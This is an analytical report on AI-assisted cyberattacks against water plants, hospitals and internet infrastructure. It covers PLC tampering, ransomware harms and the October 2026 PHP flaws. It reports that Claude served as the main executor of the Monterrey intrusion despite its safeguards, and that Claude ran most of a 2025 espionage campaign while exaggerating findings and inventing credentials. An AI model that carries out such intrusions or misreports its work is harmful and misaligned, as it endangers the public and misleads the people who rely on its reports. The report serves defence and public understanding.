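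The argument that one fix protects many is weakest for software built into other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but each device is safe only after its manufacturer adds the fix to its own software and the owner installs the update, neither of which will ever happen for some older devices.

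Gallagher's objection applies most strongly to industrial and medical equipment. Xiao and colleagues, who work for one of the companies he was criticising, agree with him about the reasons. Such equipment often has fixed maintenance windows, software that only the manufacturer can change, and guarantees that it will keep running. AI cannot shorten the delays these cause. Finding more flaws therefore helps operators little, and publishing more fixes may do harm, at least until the next maintenance window.

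Operators of such equipment can still use the compensating controls the letter recommends, such as requiring a second proof of identity from anyone who connects and keeping logs that would show an intruder. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet, and operators can adopt them without waiting for the manufacturer.

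## Water treatment plants and industrial controllers

A water treatment plant takes water from a river or well, filters it, disinfects it with a chemical such as chlorine, and pumps it into storage tanks and pipes. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that directly control machinery, handle most of the minute-to-minute operation. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program, and switches equipment on or off, usually repeating this cycle many times a second. It might start a pump when the water tower is 60% full and stop it at 90%, or add more chlorine as the flow rises.

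Operators monitor this on a screen that shows data from the controllers, and they can change settings there. An intruder who controls a PLC can therefore make the equipment malfunction and, in some cases, keep normal readings on the screen.

### Why so many controllers are old and online

A security specialist told McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that much of this technology is decades old. Repairs are slow, as with other industrial equipment, and sometimes no fix exists. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* describes a flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers that lets an intruder bypass the login. The flaw has been public since 2021 and still has no patch.

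Controllers are connected to the internet mainly for convenience, so that an operator can check a distant pump from home or a contractor can fix a fault without driving to the site. Contractors set up many of these connections for small and medium-sized utilities, sometimes with weak or default passwords, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026).

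Nobody has published a reliable count of exposed water controllers. VPNCentral's *Nearly 3,900 US industrial devices exposed as Iranian-linked hackers target Rockwell PLCs* counts industrial devices in general from internet scans, which don't show whether a device runs a town's water supply.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), the United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which supply the same residents all year. About 40,000 are small, serving at most 3,300 people each. Together they supply only 7% of customers, or about 23 million people, an average of fewer than 600 per system. A utility of that size can't employ a security specialist. Chris Hughes, one of two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR it was scary to be the only door between the Iranians and the town's water.

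Only about 420 American water plants belong to WaterISAC, the industry's organisation for sharing threat information. That is under 1% of community systems, the ones that serve year-round residents. Joshua Corman, a public safety expert, used a total of 151,000 systems and concluded that under half a percent of the sector is "paying attention to cybersecurity". His conclusion is too harsh, because about 100,000 of those systems don't serve year-round residents and a utility can take precautions such as changing its passwords without joining WaterISAC.

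Large utilities have weaknesses too. In 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water security, assessed 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them (9%). Those 97 supply 26.6 million people, more than all 40,000 small systems combined.

The EPA reported in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic legal requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. This figure measures whether utilities did the required planning, not whether hackers could get into their systems. The requirements apply only to systems serving more than 3,300 people, which certify their own compliance. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the security of control systems during their regular inspections, but it withdrew the order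 that October after three states and industry groups challenged it in court.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, eight days before the open letter, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens S7 controllers. The National Security Agency published the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), jointly with the FBI, the EPA, the Department of Energy and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies had observed attackers searching for poorly protected controllers and developing tools to attack them. The attackers used AI-generated scripts and disguised them as ordinary monitoring software.

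The agencies named critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities as the most targeted sectors. They added that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

They reported that the attackers had read and written data on controllers, possibly as a test or to prepare for later sabotage. They did not report any disruption, damage or injury, name the attackers, or say how many controllers were involved. There is no sign that the attackers had yet stopped or altered anything important.

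Siemens said it had seen no increase in attacks and that the agencies had described no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026). The food industry's information-sharing group had not heard of any specific attacks from its members either. These statements don't contradict the warning, because reconnaissance leaves a factory running normally and its owner may have nothing to report. Siemens also has a commercial reason to play down the threat.

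The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working attack tools for industrial systems. Information about the controllers' flaws was already public, and commercial scanning services list which controllers are online. But an attacker still needed working code, and writing it used to require someone who understood both industrial equipment and programming. AI can now write a first version and quickly revise it when it fails.

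This is a plausible account of what has changed, but the agencies did not say how much time or skill AI had saved, or how they knew that it had written the scripts. The account has some support from tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped to develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported these tests on 1 September.

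### Disruption at plants with Rockwell controllers

Other attackers had already disrupted American infrastructure by then. On 7 April the FBI and five other agencies warned that a group affiliated with Iran was tampering with Rockwell controllers at local governments, water systems and energy companies. Their warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), dates the disruption to March or earlier. The intruders interfered with the controllers' program files and falsified the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

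On 22 July, the FBI and its partners added more worrying details, which described tampering that would be harder to notice than an outage. At one American site, the intruders had installed a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found that intruders had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe while its operators' screens still looked normal.

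A cruder wave of attacks followed within days. It affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota between 26 and 28 July, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In later counts, TechCentral.ie reports at least 12 states, and Abdullahi's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) cites CISA's July total of more than 100 targeted systems, some of which were disrupted.

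The July attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. Some places lost water pressure and others had flooding. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR he could not recall attackers disrupting operations at so many targets at once. American intelligence officials suspected Iran but had not reached a firm conclusion when the attacks became public.

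### Did AI play any part?

No official account of the Rockwell attacks, including the agencies' July update and the notice from the FBI and EPA, mentions AI.

The July update doesn't mention AI, but that alone is weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it, because investigators usually see what an intruder did to a controller and not how the intruder prepared. An attacker who asked a chatbot how Rockwell's software works would leave no trace of it at the plant. However, all five agencies behind the Siemens warning had also signed the July update four weeks earlier. They were willing to point to AI when they saw it, so they probably had found no sign of it when they signed the update.

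The attackers also had little need for AI. An analyst at WaterISAC said the July tactics showed little sophistication and often relied on weak passwords or on controllers with no password. In the Iranian-affiliated campaign, the intruders connected using the manufacturers' programming software, which plant engineers also use.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, examines the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which signed the letter. According to a summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up a fleet of rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. It needed no custom malware because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

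In 2023, before AI models were much use for hacking, the same group had already taken over at least 75 Unitronics controllers in the United States, including some at water facilities. The devices were on the public internet with default passwords, according to the advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). Attackers can therefore disrupt a water system without AI if its controllers are exposed in this way, so utilities have reason to disconnect them from the internet before AI-enabled attacks arrive.

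### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

The best-documented use of AI against a water utility happened in Mexico in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the utility that serves the Monterrey area. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the main technical executor of the intrusion, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data. These were ordinary commercial models whose safeguards failed to prevent the misuse.

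The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. When the attacker asked Claude to explore the office network, Claude identified a server linking that network to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, although nobody had told Claude what such systems look like. Claude then researched the product and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial network.

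Dragos concludes that AI gave the attacker no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but made that equipment easier to notice and cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. This is a modest finding, and Dragos could have profited from a more frightening one. Dragos is less convincing when it uses the case to argue that firewalls and passwords are increasingly insufficient on their own. It sells the monitoring it recommends adding, and a password kept the attacker out in Monterrey.

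| Attack | Known part played by AI | How far the attackers got |
|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers, from November 2023 | None reported | Took over at least 75 devices |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Did most of the technical work | Never entered the industrial network |
| Rockwell and other controllers, from March 2026 | None reported | Changed programs, disabled alarms, interrupted operations |
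| US water systems, July 2026 | None reported | Caused pressure loss and flooding at some |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Read and wrote data, with no disruption reported |

So far, attacks in which AI is known to have helped have done less damage to industrial systems than attacks with no known AI involvement. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Siemens attackers may not have finished. Gambit also knew about Claude's role only because it had obtained the attacker's files, which investigators rarely do. Still, the summer's water attacks have no known connection to AI, so they don't prove the letter's forecast.

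### From a controller to unsafe water

A headline about a hacked water plant can mean that an intruder reached a controller, changed what the plant does, or made the water unsafe to drink. Different protections help prevent each of these, and AI weakens some of those protections much more than others.

The main protections for an industrial controller are a gateway or firewall between it and the internet, and a good password. Many of the devices attacked in July had neither. AI adds little to attacks on such devices, because anyone can look up a default password. It adds more when the controllers sit behind an office network. An intruder looking for customer records might once have overlooked the link to the pumps, but in Monterrey Claude found such a link within hours.

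**Changing a process.** An intruder who changes a password at random may stop a pump, but one who wants a particular effect has to know which value in the program controls which machine. The program files that the Iranian-affiliated group copied contain much of this information, though someone still has to understand it. AI could help most here, because a model can explain an unfamiliar program to someone who has never worked in a plant. Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's simulated industrial range suggest that models can also do some of the work alone. No agency has confirmed that AI helped anyone disrupt a real plant this way.

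Some protections at this stage don't depend on software. Many controllers have a physical switch that, in its "run" position, prevents anyone from altering the program remotely, even with a highly capable AI model. The FBI and EPA advise operators to check the program before turning the switch to "run", since this would also lock in any malicious changes.

Staff can also take manual control. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the attack stopped a pump at the treatment plant, and workers restored the flow by hand in a couple of hours. Meanwhile the town drew on stored water. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits the water tower in its headline with saving the supply. Most of the affected Minnesota utilities never went offline, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly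 Offline*.

But manual operation requires people who know how to run the plant without its controllers, and the attacks forced some utilities to operate manually for a sustained period. A utility with two operators can do this far more easily for a weekend than for a month. The FBI and EPA therefore tell utilities to practise manual operation before they need it.

Experts told NPR that poisoning a water supply remotely might be difficult, partly because the equipment limits what an intruder can do. Suppose a plant adds 2 kg of chlorine an hour to keep its water at 2 milligrams per litre. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 3 kg an hour, an intruder who runs it at full speed raises the concentration to 3 milligrams per litre at the usual flow, still below the American limit of 4. A plant with a much larger pump than it needs lacks this protection.

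The size of the pump doesn't protect against an intruder who reduces the dose, so plants also test their water. A test is most useful when it doesn't depend on the control system. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos warned that after tampering of the kind the FBI found, operators may see normal displays and receive no alerts. A technician who tests a sample by hand will still get the true result, but the sample has to be taken before the water reaches people's homes.

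Water can also become unsafe without chemical tampering. The FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In July, a pump station failure cut off water to parts of Clayton County, near Atlanta, and officials issued a brief boil-water notice. *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that officials were investigating the failure as a possible cyberattack. A boil-water notice is a precaution and does not mean that contamination has been found. In Minnesota, officials saw no indication that drinking water had become unsafe.

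AI makes the least difference at this last stage, because a model can't enlarge a dosing pump, empty a water tower or stop a technician from taking a sample. AI might help an attacker work out which plants lack these protections, but nobody has reported such a case. An attack could also do serious harm without poisoning the water. Security experts told Hughes that an intruder might burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate, and Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, points out that an attack on a treatment plant could send untreated sewage into a river.

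### What AI could change about scale

Water systems generally aren't interconnected the way the electricity grid is, the Congressional Research Service notes. An attack on one usually affects one community, so disrupting a whole country would require attacking many of them. Small towns have had some protection because a week of a skilled person's time was worth more than anything an attacker could gain from their pumps. That protection disappears if AI does the same work for a few hundred dollars.

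The July attackers reached more than 100 water systems without any known help from AI, because so many towns had the same Rockwell controllers and, in some cases, similar set-ups from outside contractors. AI will probably matter more for plants with unusual equipment or a few basic protections, which an attacker in a hurry now skips, than for those that are already easy to attack.

The first remedy for both kinds of plant is to take the controllers off the public internet, which requires no AI and which the agencies recommend in all their warnings. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had deliberately never put his system online, because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise. Utilities that need remote access must have someone install and maintain a gateway.

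In a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, researchers at Vanderbilt University are working with volunteers from the DEF CON hacking conference to train AI agents to defend water plants in real time. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) has asked Congress to extend the Circuit Rider Program, a federal programme for rural utilities, to cover cybersecurity. In 2018 Congress authorised technical help with security for water systems of every size, but by the day of the open letter it had still not designated any money for the cybersecurity part.

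## Hospitals and internet infrastructure

Hospitals and websites rely on shared services and software far more than water systems do. Several hospitals may send blood samples to the same laboratory, and millions of websites run on the same free software, so one attack or flaw can cause trouble in many places at once.

In the letter on OpenAI's page, the signatories write that hospitals and "the infrastructure that powers the internet" are "at risk", but don't explain how. They could mean that attackers are more likely to choose these targets, that the targets are easier to break into, or that a break-in does more harm.

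### How ransomware stops care

**Ransomware** is malicious software that locks an organisation's files and systems so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. Many gangs also copy the data first and threaten to publish it.

Some of the disruption comes from the hospital's own response, because switching everything off is the surest way to stop the software spreading. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on 26 October 2026 in which employees got a phone alert telling them to unplug all desktop computers. The health system, which has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, diverted ambulances for about two hours. It also suspended outpatient surgery for the day and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (SecurityWeek,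 2026).

New Mexico began restoring its systems that afternoon. A cyberattack the same month disrupted a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, more severely. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) reports that the hospital kept its emergency room open but diverted critical patients, and that staff worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network.

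When a cyberattack forces a hospital to use paper records, doctors may not be able to see a patient's allergies, last week's scan or this morning's blood test. The laboratory's machines may still work, but staff must carry each result to the ward and match it to the right patient. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. Laboratory staff reported more specimens with wrong names and case numbers, and some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with the change to paper.

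### Old equipment and the pressure to pay

Scanners and infusion pumps are hard to update for much the same reasons as a pump controller, and taking one out of use is especially difficult in an intensive care unit, where a patient is attached to it. The machine may also stay in use after support for its operating system ends. Records systems are easier to reach, but they exchange data with the laboratory, the pharmacy and the scanners, so an update that breaks one connection can delay treatment across the hospital.

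The WannaCry worm of 2017 showed the harm slow updating can do. It hit Britain's National Health Service (NHS) without targeting it, through a flaw for which a fix was already available. The attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and affected 50 hospitals, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* puts the number of hospitals at more than 80.

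Hackers could injure patients directly by tampering with some medical devices. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* cites Medtronic insulin pumps, which the company recalled because an outsider could have changed the dose wirelessly. A ransomware gang has little use for such a flaw, since locking the records system is enough to disrupt the whole hospital.

When a hospital loses its computers, it loses money and patients may die. John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association (2026), says that mostly Russian-speaking gangs target health care because delays endanger patients, which increases the pressure to pay. Filipek (2026), in *Healthcare Cyberattacks Are Changing*, likewise calls downtime the new pressure point. Stolen data adds to the pressure. Attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States published naked photographs of breast cancer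 patients.

Ransomware shut down Hollywood Presbyterian, a hospital, for ten days in 2016, and the hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports, using figures from the research firm Comparitech, that the average demand across all industries was $602,400 in the third quarter of 2026. Payment doesn't always prevent further extortion. The South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang to delete its stolen data, but the gang later tried to extort the company's clients.

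### The attack on Synnovis

Synnovis tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. A ransomware gang attacked the company on 3 June 2024 and severely delayed test results for the hospitals that depended on it, without having to break into any of them.

By 22 September the two worst-affected NHS trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The figures come from NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), which describes them as unvalidated. Nearly all the postponements came early, and in the sixteenth week the trusts postponed only six appointments and five procedures. But Synnovis had still not fully restored its blood transfusion systems, and the NHS was still appealing for donors with type O blood, which hospitals can give more widely when they cannot match a patient's type quickly.

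Postponed appointments are easier to count than injured patients, and the published counts of harm differ somewhat.

| Published | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | at least 2 | at least 11 | more than 120 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 14 | about 155 |

The January figures are from Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025), which describes the two severe cases as long-term or permanent damage to health. The June figures are from The Independent, which cites a Health Service Journal report linking nearly 600 incidents to the attack, about 170 of them harmful. One of the severe cases may have been reclassified in between.

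Also in June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died. According to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025), the trust identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The attack therefore contributed to the death, but the patient might have died without it.

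The attack led to 11,862 postponed appointments and procedures and about 170 known cases of harm, but the true number of cases is probably higher. Doctors may not link a cancer found three months late to the attack, and Straw and colleagues point out that hospital staff often report harm through the same computer systems that an attack disables.

### Do more patients die during attacks?

One patient's death rarely has a single cause, so comparing large numbers of patients gives better evidence. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces*, linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Attackers may prefer certain kinds of hospital, which would make a comparison with all other hospitals unfair. The study's appendix describes a comparison group of hospitals that were themselves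 attacked at least five weeks later.

The number of patients treated at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die in hospital, that increase would bring the number to about 4 in 100. Looking only at patients already admitted avoids the distortion that can arise when ambulances go elsewhere and the mix of new patients changes.

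Straw and colleagues report the study's estimate that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about one a month. The estimate excludes younger patients, among others, so the total number of deaths was probably higher.

*Hacked to Pieces*, an earlier version of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also looked at neighbouring hospitals. These hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat, and their own death rates did not rise. But Pham and colleagues, whose work is in Straw's review, found that at hospitals near one under attack, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Both findings can be true, because cardiac arrests are a small part of a hospital's work and a delay of minutes can decide the outcome. The 4.5% figure is imprecise, because a single attack produces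 few such cases.

Zhao and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack. But even if deaths rose by 36% for three weeks, the annual death rate would rise by only about 2%, which a study of one hospital could easily miss.

Rural patients are the least able to rely on a neighbouring hospital when their own is attacked. The nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far away for rural hospitals as for urban ones, in both distance and travel time. The diversion in Falls City may therefore have put patients at more risk than the two-hour diversion in Albuquerque, although the Falls City hospital is much smaller.

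### Hospital attacks in 2025 and 2026

Published versions of the FBI's 2025 figures for health care differ. The AHA gives 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches, a total of 642. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, the AHA may have mistaken the combined total for the ransomware figure and counted the breaches twice.

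In 2024 the FBI counted 238 ransomware attacks and 206 breaches in health care, as the AHA reported at the time. Ransomware attacks then rose by 17% in 2025 if TechTarget's number is right, or nearly doubled if the AHA's is.

A narrower count shows no rise. The Health Management Academy, an American membership organisation for health systems, searched news reports and hospital statements for cyberattacks that disrupted patient care. Van Alstin reports the results in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*.

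| Year | Attacks that disrupted care at US hospitals |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 21 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 |
| 2026, to the end of September | 8 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 11 attacks, although those in New Mexico and Nebraska came after the count closed. Hospitals fell back on paper in 58 of the 65 cases and diverted ambulances in 26. The count excludes attacks not reported publicly and all attacks on suppliers, so it would miss an American equivalent of Synnovis. Excluding suppliers is a serious omission if attackers are turning to them, as Filipek suggests.

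By contrast, Comparitech found that ransomware gangs claimed 39% more attacks on health care worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Across all industries, however, victims had confirmed only 247 of 2,627 claimed attacks. Gangs can also claim attacks on dental practices or billing firms that don't interrupt hospital care, so claims could rise without more disruption at hospitals.

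These counts can't show whether AI helped, because they record victims and consequences, not the attackers' tools. Coker mentions AI as a possible explanation for the record quarter. AI is unlikely to have played a large role in the older cases. Neprash and colleagues studied attacks from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Synnovis attack came ten months before any model solved one of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. Greig's report on the New Mexico attack appeared the day after it happened, too early for a full account of the attackers' methods.

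Attackers usually get into hospital systems through deceptive emails or known flaws in widely used software, according to McGlave and colleagues. AI models can write the emails and build exploits from published fixes for the flaws. But patients were dying as a result of ransomware attacks on hospitals years before attackers had such help.

### What keeps a website running

The signatories don't define internet infrastructure either. SiliconANGLE describes it as what "carries internet traffic", which would leave out a good deal that websites need. A patient who opens a hospital's booking page relies on at least five things:

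- The domain name system (DNS) turns the hospital's web address into the numerical address of a computer.
- Routing finds a path to that computer. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and each passes the data along.
- A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, keeps copies of the page near the patient and filters out hostile traffic.
- A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out the computers that run the booking system.
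- Open-source software, free code that anyone can use, does much of the work on those computers.

A handful of companies dominate content delivery and cloud computing, and several of them signed the letter, so they were warning partly about themselves.

### Two outages that were not attacks

Two accidents in late 2025 showed how far a failure at one of these companies can spread. Neither was an attack.

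On 20 October 2025, a fault in automated software at AWS in northern Virginia left a blank DNS entry for one of its databases. The database still worked, but other programs could no longer find its address. Many other AWS services depended on the database, so the failure spread, and full recovery took most of the day. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank in Britain, among other services.

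Cloudflare's failure came on 18 November, when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the company sends to machines across its network. The file exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. X and ChatGPT became unavailable to many users. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked after about six.

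These outages show how widely a failure can spread, but they are poor evidence that an attacker could cause one. To do so, an attacker would first have to get deep inside one of the best-defended companies in the world. Disruption from an attack may also last longer, because nobody was working against the engineers who fixed these outages. Cloudflare recovered in an afternoon, while Synnovis was still repairing its systems more than three months after it was attacked.

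Depending on one large supplier can still be the safer choice. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own servers, with a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, 20 of them suffer one each year. If all 1,000 move to a supplier with a 0.1% chance, the average falls to one hospital a year, but all 1,000 would fail together about once every 1,000 years. No neighbouring hospital would then be working to take the displaced patients. In the attacks that McGlave and colleagues studied, neighbouring hospitals took most of them. The largest attack in the Health Management Academy's count, in May 2024, took electronic records offline at about 140 hospitals of one national chain.

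### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language for building web pages on the server before sending them to visitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that about 70% of websites use it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

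Constantin's headline credits AI with finding both PHP flaws. OpenAI said only that the security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). The history of one flaw goes back to an outside audit in 2024, well before these models existed.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes what happened after that audit, drawing on a statement by the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. The security team couldn't agree on a fix because some of the options would have broken existing websites or required changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. They worked on it off and on for months, until a review by AI companies in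 August 2026 drew serious attention to both flaws.

The last stage went badly too. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the security community "stumbled across the finish line". The foundation had to publish information earlier than planned. On the day of the fix, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, which affected users much as an attack would have.

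OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. If so, defenders used nearly all of that lead before the fix came out. They had known of the danger since August, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

The episode also connects the letter's warnings about hospitals and internet infrastructure, since hospitals have websites and the AHA included the PHP flaws in its news for members. Until PHP's maintainers released a fix, a hospital could only take its site down or put some other protection in front of it.

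Neither the exploitation of the Linux flaw CopyFail nor the intrusion at Hugging Face, both in 2026, caused an outage as large as those at AWS and Cloudflare.

### Three meanings of "at risk"

"Internet infrastructure" covers both Amazon and a small group of PHP developers, whose defences have little in common, so they need separate columns.

| Meaning | Hospitals | Large internet companies | Shared open-source software |
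|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier to be attacked | Yes, as a sector | No comparable count | Very likely once a serious flaw is public |
| Easier to breach | Probably | No | Depends on who maintains and updates it |
| More harmful when breached | Yes, including deaths | Very wide reach | Very wide reach |

The evidence that cyberattacks harm hospitals is stronger than the evidence that hospitals are likelier targets, which is weaker than the headlines suggest. Health care led the FBI's combined count in 2025, but it was only 13 ahead of financial services if its total was 460 rather than 642. In 2024, critical manufacturing reported more ransomware attacks than health care did, 258 to 238. The chance of an attack on any particular hospital was also low, at least in the past. Attacks from 2016 through 2021 affected 163 American hospitals, about 4% of the total.

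Nobody publishes how many attacks on hospitals fail, so the evidence that hospitals are easy to breach is indirect. Their old equipment and tight budgets make it plausible. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, describes rural hospitals that already struggle with few patients and rising costs. Yet the hospitals attacked up to 2021 were busier than average and less often rural, which suggests that ransomware gangs did not simply pick the weakest. They may have chosen hospitals with more money, or with more employees who could open a malicious email. As with small water systems, cheaper attacks could make small hospitals worth attacking too.

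Large internet companies fit only the last of the three meanings. They have strong defences and can fix their own systems quickly, but a successful attack could affect more people in an hour than the attack on Synnovis did in four months. Most of those people would suffer less than a patient waiting for blood, unless a hospital needs the service that fails. Straw and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to work out in advance how a failure in one department would affect the others. A hospital that has done this can move its most vulnerable patients early, whether the cause is ransomware or a blank entry in another organisation's database.

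## Whether AI-enabled attacks have become more widespread

After a break-in, investigators have to judge from commands, files and log entries whether an AI model took part. Often they cannot tell, because a script written by a model looks much like one written by a person. CrowdStrike lists professional-looking comments among the features of AI-written scripts it has found, and describes other scripts as only "likely" written by a model.

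A few cases have better evidence, either because the AI developer can read what the attacker asked its model to do or because investigators obtained the attacker's own files, as Gambit Security did after the attack on Monterrey's water utility. But no developer can see what a criminal asks an open-weight model run privately, so the known cases probably overrepresent closed models.

Better detection can also make AI-enabled attacks appear to increase. Suppose AI plays a part in 1,000 attacks every month. If investigators recognise AI's role in 2% of them in August and 10% in November, the number of known cases rises from 20 to 100, even though the number of attacks has not changed.

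The term "AI-enabled" is also so broad that figures on such attacks are hard to interpret. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. An attack could count as "linked" if the gang only used a chatbot to translate its ransom note, so the figure means little unless readers know how much of the work AI did.

### A scale of AI involvement

A simple scale makes it easier to compare cases.

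| Level | What the AI model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writes emails, researches targets, sorts stolen data | Everything that touches the victim's systems |
| Tools | Writes scripts, malware or exploits | Run them |
| Operation | Runs commands on the victim's systems | Direct the main steps |
| Delegation | Carries out most of the attack and chooses the steps | Pick the target and review the results |
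| No attacker | Attacks a target that nobody chose | Nothing |

Each case belongs at the highest level the evidence supports, but many will lack enough evidence to be placed. For example, an official who blames "AI-enabled tools" without giving details could mean anything from the second row to the fourth.

The scale measures how much of the work AI did, not how much damage the attack caused. A person with a stolen password can shut down a hospital without AI, and an attack fully delegated to AI may fail at the first login.

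### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-known case of delegation came almost a year before the letter. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group used Claude against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people mainly approving a few important decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets.

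Critics objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their logs. They also pointed out that an AI company gains attention by describing its product as a powerful weapon. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details, which must have slowed the attackers down.

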